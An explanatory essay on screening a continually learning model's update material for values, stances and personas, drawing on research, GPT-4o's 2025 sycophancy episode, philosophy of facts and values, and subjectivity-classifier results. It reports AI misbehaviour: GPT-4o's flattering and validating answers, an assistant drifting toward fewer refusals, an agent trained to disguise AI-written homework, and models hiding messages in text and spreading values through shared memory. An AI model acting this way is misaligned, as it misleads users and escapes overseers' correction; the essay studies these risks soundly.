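# Screening a Deployed Model's Learning Material for Values, Stances and Personas

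## What is being screened, and why?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it language and factual knowledge. They then train it on a smaller set of examples and ratings that shape which requests it refuses, how it handles contested questions and what tone it takes. Most developers stop changing the weights before release, so the weights contain no information about later events, and the model can repeat the same mistake with the same customer for months.

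Continual learning research tries to let a model keep learning while it is in use. This creates a problem for AI safety because the same weights carry both a model's knowledge and its values, so a model that keeps learning may lose the values its developers gave it. One possible answer is a screen that would examine each piece of learning material before it changes the weights, let facts and skills through, and hold back value-laden material. Material is value-laden if it contains or conveys a judgement of what is good or right or what should be done, a stance (a position for or against something), or a persona (the character a model presents, including its tone, traits and typical attitudes).

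### How a model can learn after release

A developer can change a released model's weights by training it further on new material, which practitioners call fine-tuning when the set of examples is small. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the software around the model writes notes into an external memory, a store of text that the model can look up when it answers.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), models such as Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their users while in service. Their weights stay fixed until their developers collect feedback, then train, evaluate and release a new version. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it is reading stored text. An operator can delete a harmful document from this kind of external memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful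 pattern from the weights.

Some research systems already update the weights during use. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for software agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. The model runs on a server, and users' devices send back a record of each exchange. A separate judge model rates each answer based on what followed it, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a test result. It rates the answer several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes a reward. If the reaction contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request, records how the model's word probabilities change, and trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The training objective is a weighted sum of the reward signal and the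 hint signal.

With simulated users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Real users may behave differently, but the result shows that such a method needs little interaction. It also shows that the most developed designs for learning during deployment are built to learn users' preferences, which a facts-only screen would have to block.

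### The learning material

An update candidate is material from deployment that a developer might use to change the weights. News and reference documents are the simplest kind. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers had Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, learn from the differences between four Wikipedia snapshots dated between November 2025 and February 2026. They separately measured how well it answered questions about changed and unchanged facts. One reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, averaged 1.6 points above the baseline across the series. Two other methods, which had done well at accumulating knowledge from noisy material, struggled to learn the changes. Automatically rewriting the model's instructions taught it the new facts but made it worse on older ones, so even encyclopaedia edits can affect knowledge they do not mention.

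User corrections are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user telling an agent that it should have checked the file first, which teaches a skill but is also a judgement about what the agent ought to have done. Records of completed tasks have a similar mixture. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that keep their weights frozen and learn through external memory. Its experiments used two forms of feedback: a single bit for whether the final state of a database matched the right answer, and the correct sequence of actions, which the agent received once after a failure. The benchmark supplied both without error. In a real deployment, the single bit might come from a customer who confirms that a problem is solved, and a customer's idea of "solved" can include having got what they wanted.

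Ratings, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, contain no text. A text-based screen can therefore examine only the rated conversation, which may consist entirely of plain facts.

### The steps of a screen

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer its customers, and after a bad exchange an employee writes to the model: "Refunds now run for 60 days, not 30. And stop giving in to people who are obviously lying."

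The screen first splits the material into units. If each sentence is a unit, the screen can keep one sentence of a message and drop another. If each message is a unit, the screen must keep or drop the whole message. Splitting messages into sentences, however, can remove context that would have revealed a stance.

Next it scores each unit, for instance from 0 (purely factual) to 1 (clearly value-laden). The score may come from a small classifier trained on labelled examples, a large model that answers a question about the text, or an estimate of how training on the item would change the model. The refund sentence might get 0.1 and the sentence about liars 0.9.

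The screen then compares each score with a threshold, here 0.5. It admits the refund sentence. It can reject the other sentence, set it aside for a person to review, or rewrite it as "The shop checks refund claims for signs of abuse", which keeps a fact about the shop and drops the instruction to be harder on people.

Two numbers describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of value-laden items that the screen catches: value-laden items flagged ÷ all value-laden items.
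- The false-positive rate is the share of factual items that it wrongly flags: factual items flagged ÷ all factual items.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 update candidates are value-laden and the other 900 are factual. The screen flags 80 of the value-laden candidates and 45 of the factual ones, so its recall is 80 per cent and its false-positive rate is 5 per cent. It lets 20 value-laden items into training and keeps out 45 useful facts. A lower threshold might catch 95 of the value-laden candidates but flag 180 factual ones, raising recall to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate to 20 per cent.

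The mix of material matters as much as the threshold. If the same 100 value-laden items are among 9,900 factual ones and the original rates hold, the screen flags 80 value-laden items and 495 factual ones. About six in seven flagged items are then false alarms, so anyone who reviews flagged material by hand will spend most of their time on harmless items.

### The case for screening, and doubts about it

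The fullest statement of the problem is in "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", a sequence of posts published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, explains that developers choose the tasks a model trains on before release. They can remove or change tasks that reward bad behaviour, and add enough material on alignment (the fit between a model's goals and what people intend) to keep the model aligned. A model that learns in deployment gets most of its later training from the work people give it. By default, nobody has selected that work with alignment in mind, and the training target becomes doing well at the job.

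The paper compares this with people who learn at work. Staff whose firm rewards billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The paper also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Such training doesn't need to include any sentence that recommends cheating, because success at the task already depends on it.

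The second part of the argument is that continual learning removes what the post calls the last-mover advantage of safety measures. Developers currently apply safety training and run their evaluations just before release, and nothing the model meets afterwards changes its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates itself to satisfy its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. Over thousands of exchanges, the assistant learns that refusing was usually a mistake, and it refuses less often, even though nobody attacked it.

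Neither argument rests on measurements of a deployed model that learns continuously, but ordinary fine-tuning provides some experimental support. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026), a set of talk slides, cites a finding that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. This makes the worry more credible but also makes screening a less credible remedy, since a screen for value-laden content would presumably have admitted those datasets.

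The sequence itself raises doubts about filters that run during deployment. A malicious user can feed a learning agent harmful items one at a time, which is harder to detect than a single upload of the same material. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service receive the material in one upload and can check it whole. The argument concerns keeping dangerous information from a model, but it also applies to values, since a stance can build up from pieces that each look harmless. The sequence also describes ways values can change without starting from outside material. An agent might reflect on its goals, find that they conflict, and resolve the conflict by prioritizing one. Several copies of the model might then pass the result to one another through a shared memory. A screen on incoming documents would miss both the change and its spread unless it also covered what the agent writes for itself.

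Their view is more favourable when the agent stores what it has learned as text, because a filter can then work on what the agent retained as well as on what it saw. If a user's long complaint ends up as one note in external memory, a reviewer can read, edit or delete the note, whereas weight updates can't be read in a comparable way.

Text storage has weaknesses too. Redwood Research's May 2025 post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that a readable memory may perform worse than an unreadable one and that models may find it easy to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The sequence adds that text files are easy to copy, which would help a self-replicating agent spread. It also suggests that the hardest work, such as original research in mathematics or on cancer, could still require unrestricted changes to the weights. If so, text storage makes screening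 easier mainly where the learning is modest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT changed character in April 2025 after OpenAI trained it on users' reactions. OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

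OpenAI gave two accounts of the cause. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had adjusted the model's default personality, given too much weight to short-term feedback, and ended up with answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on 2 May and discusses the reward signals used in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings,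 which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. It added that stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

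The episode shows that feedback from ordinary users can help shift a model's persona in a product with 500 million weekly users. It is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither post reports a test that removed one change at a time. The update was also meant to alter the model's personality, so the sycophancy was partly an intended kind of change that went too far.

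This case is hard to screen for. A thumbs-up on a correct, neutral answer would pass any test of content, as would nearly every other rating OpenAI collected. The preference for agreement is visible only in what a large number of ratings reward in total. To keep such a preference out, a developer would have to treat ratings in general as value-laden, or test how a whole batch of them changes the model. The update also mixed ratings with fresher data, so the factual changes and the persona shift reached users together.

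### Who has proposed to limit updates to facts and skills

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete proposal for such a screen on a deployed model, though several writers have described parts of one.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of how language models work, makes this division: "alignment shapes the model's preferences and behavior, whereas continual learning updates the model's knowledge". This describes the purpose of each kind of training but gives no way to keep them separate. In the paper's notation, both divide the model's weights into a frozen part and a small trainable part, θ = (θ_frozen, θ_trainable), and change only the trainable part. Nothing in that equation prevents an update meant to add knowledge from also changing preferences. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes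 the same objection, that no firewall separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable.

Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) comes closest to stating the aim of screening and also contains the strongest objection to it. Herd, who writes about the alignment of future, more general AI systems, thinks it would be ideal to stop an agent from learning beliefs that shift its alignment, but he doubts that anyone can neatly separate those beliefs from the learning that makes the agent useful. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian, though the child has learned only a fact. Similarly, an AI system that came to believe that "people" includes some animals or AIs would apply its existing commitment to help people very differently. If Herd is right, even a screen that caught all value-laden text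 would miss some material that changes a model's values.

His other post on the subject, *System 2 alignment*, sketches a check to run before an agent stores a new belief in memory. The agent or a fresh copy of the same model would ask, "Would this action update my beliefs in ways that might change my effective alignment?" The review could refer to a written set of principles and be more careful with more important decisions. Because it would consider a belief's effect, it could in principle catch cases that a test of wording misses. Herd reports no test of the idea and thinks it is too early to draw even preliminary conclusions about whether methods of this kind will work.

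Other partial proposals protect the model's values and leave the incoming material unchanged. In her slides, Chan asks whether existing continual-learning algorithms could give a model "unchanging core beliefs modules", and she lists how to know what to keep constant and what to update as an open problem. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which new experience touches the edges and fundamental values sit near the centre. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could require stable components for safety behaviour and separate "plastic" components that learn, though it says none of its suggestions is fully developed. The sequence proposes a small amount of renewed character training, perhaps daily, before the updated model goes back into service. Each proposal would work alongside a screen, and none requires anyone to decide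 which sentences are factual.

Gating is closer in form to screening. *STABLE* (2025) puts a gate in front of each update and measures how far the update moves the model, for example by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Gates that allowed similar amounts of movement led to different accuracy, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its quality. Such a gate also ignores the content of the material, and a large factual correction may move a model further than a small change of attitude. Sorting material by content would be hard too. The paper lists "policy changes" beside new facts and specialist terms as things a deployed model might need to learn, and a new policy is both a fact about an organisation and a rule about what to do.

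The sequence comes closest to describing a working screen in a passage on AI control, a set of methods for using models that one does not fully trust. It suggests that the learning algorithm could withhold an update until a monitor approves the output in question, with little expected loss of capability. This monitor would look for unsafe behaviour. To screen for values instead, someone would have to decide what the monitor should check for.

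Keeping values fixed could also block useful corrections. The sequence lists as a benefit of continual learning that developers could quickly retrain a model that behaves badly in a new situation. Such retraining is meant to change the model's values, so a screen that admitted only facts and skills would reject it unless developers had a separate route for their own changes.

No developer appears to have said that it limits its updates in this way. In May 2025 Redwood Research knew of no frontier company whose safety policy or published research dealt with the spread of bad values through a model's long-term memory. OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode by promising to test new versions for sycophancy after training and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. Its reward signals already measure whether users like an answer and whether the answer follows the company's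 written principles for model behaviour. OpenAI says the five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT focused on personality and helpfulness.

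## What makes a piece of text value-laden?

A classifier needs a written definition of "value-laden", and the term covers at least four properties of a text: subjective wording, normative claims, stance and persona. These often occur together, as in an angry editorial, but each can occur without the others, so a screen for one will miss texts that a screen for another would catch.

### Four things a screen might look for

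Subjective wording is language that expresses the writer's feelings, opinions or point of view. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual signs: adjectives of opinion such as "terrible", hedges such as "I think", first-person phrases, intensifiers and exclamation marks. Researchers have long used such signs to build word lists and classifiers that separate subjective sentences from objective ones. The signs are unreliable because a writer can express an attitude without any of them, and because sarcasm reverses their meaning, as when someone claims to love sitting in traffic for hours.

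A normative claim is about what someone ought to do, or what is right, wrong, permitted or forbidden. It can be unemotional, as in "Visitors must leave by eight." The sentence "I burst into tears when the scan came back clear" is emotional but not normative, because it describes an event without recommending anything. A filter for emotional language would therefore block the sentence about the scan and let the rule about visitors through.

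A stance always has a target. Song and colleagues describe stance detection as working out whether an author is for, against or neutral on a specific topic. A stance classifier therefore needs a topic to classify a text, and a screen's developer can't list in advance every topic future documents will cover. Stances can also depend on background knowledge. In the survey's example, "We need another Einstein in our time", the complaint about the present is clear only to a reader who knows that Einstein stands for genius.

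A text can show a persona, such as a transcript of the assistant's jokes, or describe one, such as an instruction to be more formal. The greeting "Good morning! Lovely to hear from you again!" makes no factual claim and takes no side on any issue, but a model trained on thousands of such greetings could become chattier with everyone.

Research on these four properties is uneven. The survey by Song and colleagues covers eight tasks, including sentiment analysis, emotion recognition and stance detection, but none of them deals with normative claims or persona. It mentions moral sentiment only as a related subject outside its scope.

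### Eight candidates from a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers staff questions and helps with scheduling, and one day's use produces eight update candidates. The table shows how a careful reader might label each of these invented examples under the four definitions.

| Update candidate | Subjective wording | Normative claim | Stance | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage figure: "The maximum daily dose for patients over 75 is now 3 g." | No | Disputed | No | No |
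| Guideline: "Clinicians should offer a kidney test before starting this drug." | No | Yes | Yes, for the test | No |
| Nurse's message: "The new visiting policy is callous." | Yes | Implied | Yes, against the policy | No |
| Note: "Dr Rahman prefers blunt answers." | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transcript in which the assistant calls a doctor's routine letter "superb" | Yes | No | Yes, for the letter | Yes |
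| Report: "The ethics board held that staff must not hide a diagnosis from an adult patient." | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Code fix that stops the scheduler from booking one nurse for two shifts at once | No | No | No | No |
| True article that lists one treatment's harms and none of its benefits | No | No | Implied, against the treatment | No |

Of the eight candidates, only the code fix gets a clear no under all four definitions, and none gets a yes under all four. A cautious screen that rejected any candidate flagged or disputed under at least one definition would admit only the code fix, while a lenient screen that rejected only candidates meeting all four would reject nothing.

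Screens that use a single definition do little better. A filter for subjective wording stops the nurse example and the flattering transcript but lets through the one-sided article and the note about Dr Rahman. A filter for normative claims lets the flattering transcript through and stops the kidney-test guideline, which the hospital has good reason to teach its assistant. A persona filter stops the transcript and lets the guideline through. A stance filter stops both, because the guideline clearly favours the test and the transcript clearly favours the letter.

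The label for the dosage sentence is disputed because anyone can check the number in the current formulary, but calling it a "maximum" means clinicians should not exceed it. Whoever set the limit also weighed pain relief against harm to older patients. Most people would call the sentence factual, but an annotator who applied the definition of a normative claim literally could defend either label.

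The code fix is uncontroversial because everyone agrees that a nurse can't work two shifts at once. If the same change also moved part-time nurses to the back of the queue for holiday requests, it would decide a question of fairness without mentioning fairness. A classifier would have to work out what the program does to notice this.

### Reported values, rules and words that judge

A sentence about an ethics board's ruling, such as "The board held that staff must not hide a diagnosis," is a hard case because it reports a norm without asserting it. It is true if the board made that ruling, and a reporter who disagreed with the board could write it.

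People seem to discount quoted opinions more readily than language models do. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5 score the same texts for subjectivity from 0 to 100. GPT-5 gave far higher scores than people did to many news stories that contained quotations. The widest gap, 70.3 points, was on a short news story of this kind. The researchers think this is probably because people treated a quoted opinion as somebody else's, whereas GPT-5 scored it as part of the text. GPT-5's approach is an error for most purposes, but it may be useful in a screen, since training exposes the model to a norm whether or not "the board held that" comes before it.

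Reported speech also neutralises some words better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, someone who reports that Pam called a show lewd need not think anything is wrong with the show, but someone who reports Pam's use of an ethnic slur still conveys some of its contempt. A rule that admits all reported speech would therefore admit some material that is still value-laden.

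Rules raise a related difficulty because a rule is also a fact about the institution that made it. A visitor could check "The hospital requires two signatures for opioid orders" against the rulebook, but the sentence also directs staff. An editor could change the guideline in the batch from "clinicians should offer a kidney test" to "the hospital's guideline recommends a kidney test", which is a description and loses no information. An assistant that learned either version would probably give clinicians the same advice, so the rewording would pass the screen but may make no difference to the model. Blocking both versions would keep the assistant from learning how the hospital works. It is more useful to ask whether the model learns the rule as this hospital's rule or as its own view, which it will carry into other conversations. The wording only partly determines this.

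The nurse's word "callous" is what philosophers call a thick term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Thick terms such as "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" both express a judgment and describe what is being judged, while thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" express a judgment but describe very little. For example, an act is selfish only if the person gave some priority to their own interests over other people's. In Williams's account, whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

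It would be false to call a policy "callous" if it let families stay all night. The nurse's message therefore contains information about the policy, which a screen would discard along with the judgement. Thick terms are also common in flat professional prose. A medical record may describe a patient as "non-compliant", a treatment as "futile" or a request as "drug-seeking". Each term is used both to describe and to judge, without the usual signs of subjective wording.

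### Can facts and values be separated at all?

The idea behind a facts-only screen resembles Hume's Law, which philosophers now understand as the principle that no set of purely non-evaluative premises supports an evaluative conclusion. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. For example, "This drug damages the kidneys of one patient in fifty" does not by itself show that doctors ought to stop prescribing it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the risk is too high for the benefit.

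This implies that a fact alone carries no value, but a deployed model already has values from its earlier training, and those can supply the missing premise. Herd's child who gives up meat after learning where it comes from has broken no rule of logic, because the new fact combines with the child's existing concern for animals. Hume's Law limits what follows from a set of statements, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave after learning them, which is what the developer of a screen needs to know.

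Thick terms threaten the principle itself. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Since calling an act rude condemns it, a condemnation appears to follow from a plain description. A common reply, which follows a pattern set by R. M. Hare, applies the same reasoning to "lewd", a word whose judgement many people reject. By that reasoning, anyone who accepts that a display is overtly sexual must accept that it is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. Yet many people accept the description and don't condemn the display. A defender of Foot can answer that refusing to use a word doesn't make it inapplicable, just as a dried plum is still a prune when someone avoids the word "prune".

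The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to rewrite flagged material. If Foot's critics are right, an editor can remove the condemnation by replacing "rude" with a description of what happened. On Foot's view this would fail, because the description itself implies the condemnation.

A second argument, which philosophers trace to John McDowell, is that nobody could write such replacements systematically. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty include kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, but not the pain of a spinal tap. No neutral description seems to cover all cruel acts and only those, so no dictionary could translate "cruel" into value-free language. An editor can still describe what one policy did to one family, but must judge in each case which details to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "pain" as a counterexample. The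 word is plausibly descriptive, but it may be equally impossible to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain. If so, the difficulty of translating "cruel" doesn't prove that its meaning contains a judgement. The judgement might come from the way people normally use the word.

Hilary Putnam made this entanglement central to *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He argued that if nobody can split "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate mark of disapproval, then language does not divide into factual statements and value judgements. He added that science itself depends on values, since researchers must rely on a preference for simple, coherent theories before they can settle what the facts are. Taken at full strength, the argument implies that there is no purely factual category of text for a facts-only screen to select.

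One reply is that a distinction can be useful even if its boundary is blurred. The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested making a long list of the terms that people would generally place on the "is" side and treating the rest as evaluative. He accepted that the boundary may be vague and that a word such as "honest" may have no definite place. "Square" and "wrong" still do. Putnam himself allowed that separating ethical judgements from other kinds is useful in some contexts; he objected to the belief that the division is absolute. A hospital can put the scheduling fix and the nurse's complaint in different categories without a theory of value.

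The reply is sound, but a rough distinction works best where unclear cases are rare or unimportant. Thick words are common in writing about patients, crime, war and politics, where a developer has most reason to worry about a model's values, and much rarer in material about software or drug doses. A screen would therefore make more mistakes in the subjects where mistakes matter most.

### Labels for text and labels for effects

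All four definitions produce text labels, which describe an item's content. An effect label instead describes how training on the item changes the model. To find one, a developer could train a copy of the model on the item, ask both versions the same questions about contested topics, and compare their answers and tone.

The two kinds of label can differ in either direction. The kidney-test guideline has a normative text label, but training on it might change only the assistant's advice about kidney tests. The note about Dr Rahman is a true statement about one person's preference. It would make the assistant blunt with Dr Rahman if stored in external memory, but if trained into the weights along with hundreds of similar notes from busy doctors, it might make the assistant blunt with a frightened patient. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI partly blames for GPT-4o's sycophancy had no text to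 label.

A safety screen exists to keep a model's values and character stable, so the effect label is the one that matters. Text labels are proxies for it, useful only to the extent that a text's content predicts its effect on the model. Chan's example of benign datasets that weaken safety training shows that this prediction can fail badly.

Most classifiers still supply text labels, largely because of cost. Gailit and colleagues paid their annotators one euro per text. An effect label needs a training run, and the influence of a single item may be too small to measure. The result also depends on the model, the training method and the other items in the batch, so the same article could be harmless to one model and harmful to another. Screening also has to happen before the deployed model trains on the item, which means predicting the effect or measuring it on a copy of the model.

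Anyone can also check a text label by reading the item and dispute it, whereas settling a dispute over an effect label would take another experiment. A test of effects finds only the changes its questions cover, which is why OpenAI's evaluations missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### How far people agree on the line

People would have to agree on text labels before a developer could train a classifier to reproduce them. A well-known test of this agreement is *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,035 US adults conducted in February and March 2018. The researchers defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate. They defined an opinion statement as one that reflected the speaker's values and beliefs and that evidence could not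 definitively settle. Respondents sorted five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements into these two groups.

Between 54 and 80 per cent of respondents gave the right answer for each of the ten clear statements. Only 26 per cent classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 per cent did so for all five opinions. On average, respondents got 69.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

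The easiest statement to classify was "Abortion should be legal in most cases", which contains an explicit "should". The hardest was that immigrants who are in the US illegally have some rights under the Constitution, which 44 per cent of respondents called an opinion. Like the hospital example, it is a fact about what an institution's rules provide. Among the opinions, respondents did worst on one phrased as a description, that illegal immigrants "are a very big problem" for the country. Ten statements on heated subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that explicit norms are easier to recognise than statements about rules or judgements phrased as descriptions.

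Political allegiance influenced the answers. Among Democrats, 89 per cent recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans. The statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy is an opinion, but 37 per cent of Democrats and 17 per cent of Republicans called it factual. A screen trained on labels from a politically lopsided group of annotators could therefore misclassify one side's opinions as facts.

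The borderline statements resemble much of the text a deployed model would encounter. One was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism. The other was a claim that voter fraud had "undermined" US election results. Evidence is relevant to that claim, but the verb is vague. Most respondents classed both statements as opinions (74 and 66 per cent respectively). A classifier that followed the majority would reject forecasts and loosely worded causal claims, many of which are useful.

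The results held up in a later survey, with somewhat lower scores. In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) analysed a 2019 YouGov survey that repeated Pew's ten clear statements and added two. On average, respondents classified 64.6 per cent of the repeated statements correctly, and 45.7 per cent of respondents did no better than guessing across all twelve. Only 26 per cent recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a factual claim, although evidence can disprove it. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people classed a false claim as an opinion because they thought others were entitled to hold it.

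Mettler and Mondak separate errors that favoured the respondent's own party from all other errors. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer of the other errors but about as many partisan ones, so hiring knowledgeable annotators would leave most of the political slant in place. Mettler and Mondak also had doubts about Pew's answer key. The statement that the armed group ISIS had lost "a significant portion" of its territory counts as factual, but "significant" is a judgement. In hindsight they would call the statement borderline, even though ISIS had lost 95 per cent of its territory by the end of 2017.

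Some of the partisan gap comes from insincere answers. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair report four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel in 2021 and 2022. Some respondents said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it as fact or opinion, which gave them another place to express their politics. By comparing them with the other respondents, Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated the partisan gap by about 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. Accuracy did not improve significantly, because some of the insincere answers had been right by accident. A developer who collects labels could easily add the extra question, but should expect it to reduce slant without improving accuracy.

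These respondents were all members of the public sorting isolated political sentences, so their scores are a poor guide to what trained annotators could do with whole documents. The Estonian dataset is closer to that task. It contains 1,000 texts: 150 news articles, 150 opinion pieces and 700 random web pages, many of them advertisements. Four annotators, instructed that no text had a single correct rating, rated every text from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective).

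In a pilot with 60 texts, two other annotators, one of whom later became the fourth annotator, had agreed closely. Their scores had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. In the full dataset, the correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.525 to 0.675. They disagreed partly because they used the scale differently. One annotator gave 391 texts a 0 and 234 texts a 100, treating the scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

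On 220 texts, one of the first three annotators scored more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Four months later, two of the three rated those texts again, along with 30 others for comparison. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, but less closely with their own earlier scores, at 0.579 and 0.419. The improvement in agreement is partly to be expected, because texts chosen for extreme disagreement will include some where an annotator simply slipped, and slips rarely recur. The weak match with their own earlier scores is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a fixed line for what counts as value-laden, since the same people moved it within four months.

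In interviews, the annotators gave reasons that correspond to different definitions. One looked first at the adjectives and then at the text's purpose, and rated a sales pitch as more subjective even if it had no subjective adjectives. This combines subjective wording with something closer to stance. One wondered whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" was objective or subjective, which is a question about normative claims. One also felt that a run of subjective texts made the next one seem more objective, so the order in which reviewers see update candidates could change their labels.

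The annotators' confidence had no statistically significant correlation with their disagreement (−0.09), so a developer couldn't find the contested texts by asking annotators which ones they were unsure about. The developer would have to compare several people's scores for each text, which multiplies the cost of each label. Gailit and colleagues argue against discarding contested texts, because the disagreements are evidence about what makes subjectivity hard to judge. A developer who removed them to get cleaner training data would be training a classifier without the cases that people find hardest.

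## How accurately can classifiers label text as factual or value-laden?

Several kinds of tool try to separate factual text from value-laden text. Developers built them for fact-checkers and researchers who study opinion, and tested them mostly on news and social media posts. The most thoroughly tested tools detect subjective wording. In one team's experiments on English news sentences, no method caught more than about three-quarters of the subjective sentences, and the two methods with the fewest false alarms caught 39 and 59 per cent.

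### How the tools reach a verdict

A fine-tuned sentence classifier starts from an encoder, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Developers add a final layer that converts those numbers into a probability that the sentence is subjective, then train the classifier on sentences labelled by people. Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini (2025) describe a typical example in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025*. They also gave the final layer three numbers from a separate model that estimates whether a sentence's tone is positive, neutral or negative, because they expected opinions to be more emotional than reports.

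A prompted large model needs no labelled training set. The developer writes down what counts as subjective, perhaps adds a few labelled examples, and asks the model to label the text. This makes the definition easier to change. A developer who also wanted to catch rules or persona descriptions could say so in the instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labelled data.

A stance detector needs a target as well as a text. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists with a detector that sorts YouTube comments into those that support, deny or question the video, using the video's title as the target. An update candidate seldom has a title that states what the dispute is about.

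Detectors of human values or moral language use a fixed list of categories, such as security, tradition or fairness, to label the values a text appeals to. Screening would also require identifying whether the text endorses each value, rejects it or only reports that somebody holds it.

### The CheckThat! 2025 results

CheckThat! is a yearly competition for fact-checking tools. From 2023 to 2025 it included a task in which systems label single sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which more than 20 teams submitted 436 valid runs. The data contained about 14,000 sentences in nine languages. Teams received training sentences in five languages but none in Greek, Polish, Romanian or Ukrainian. The English test sentences came from 11 articles on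 controversial topics.

The organisers ranked systems by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines recall with precision, which for the subjective class is the share of flagged sentences that really are subjective:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for subjective sentences and the F1 for objective ones, and a perfect score is 1. The averaging matters because the classes are unequal in size. The English test set had 215 objective sentences and 85 subjective ones, so a model that always answered "objective" would be right 72 per cent of the time. One encoder that Heil and Bang (2025) trained for *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* failed in this way, with an F1 of 0.84 on objective sentences and 0.00 on subjective ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.42.

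The table shows the best score in each language beside the organisers' baseline, a simple classifier on top of a multilingual encoder. The last column shows how much the annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The organisers used different agreement statistics for different languages, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

| Language | Training data | Baseline | Best macro-F1 | Annotator agreement |
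|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | Yes | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
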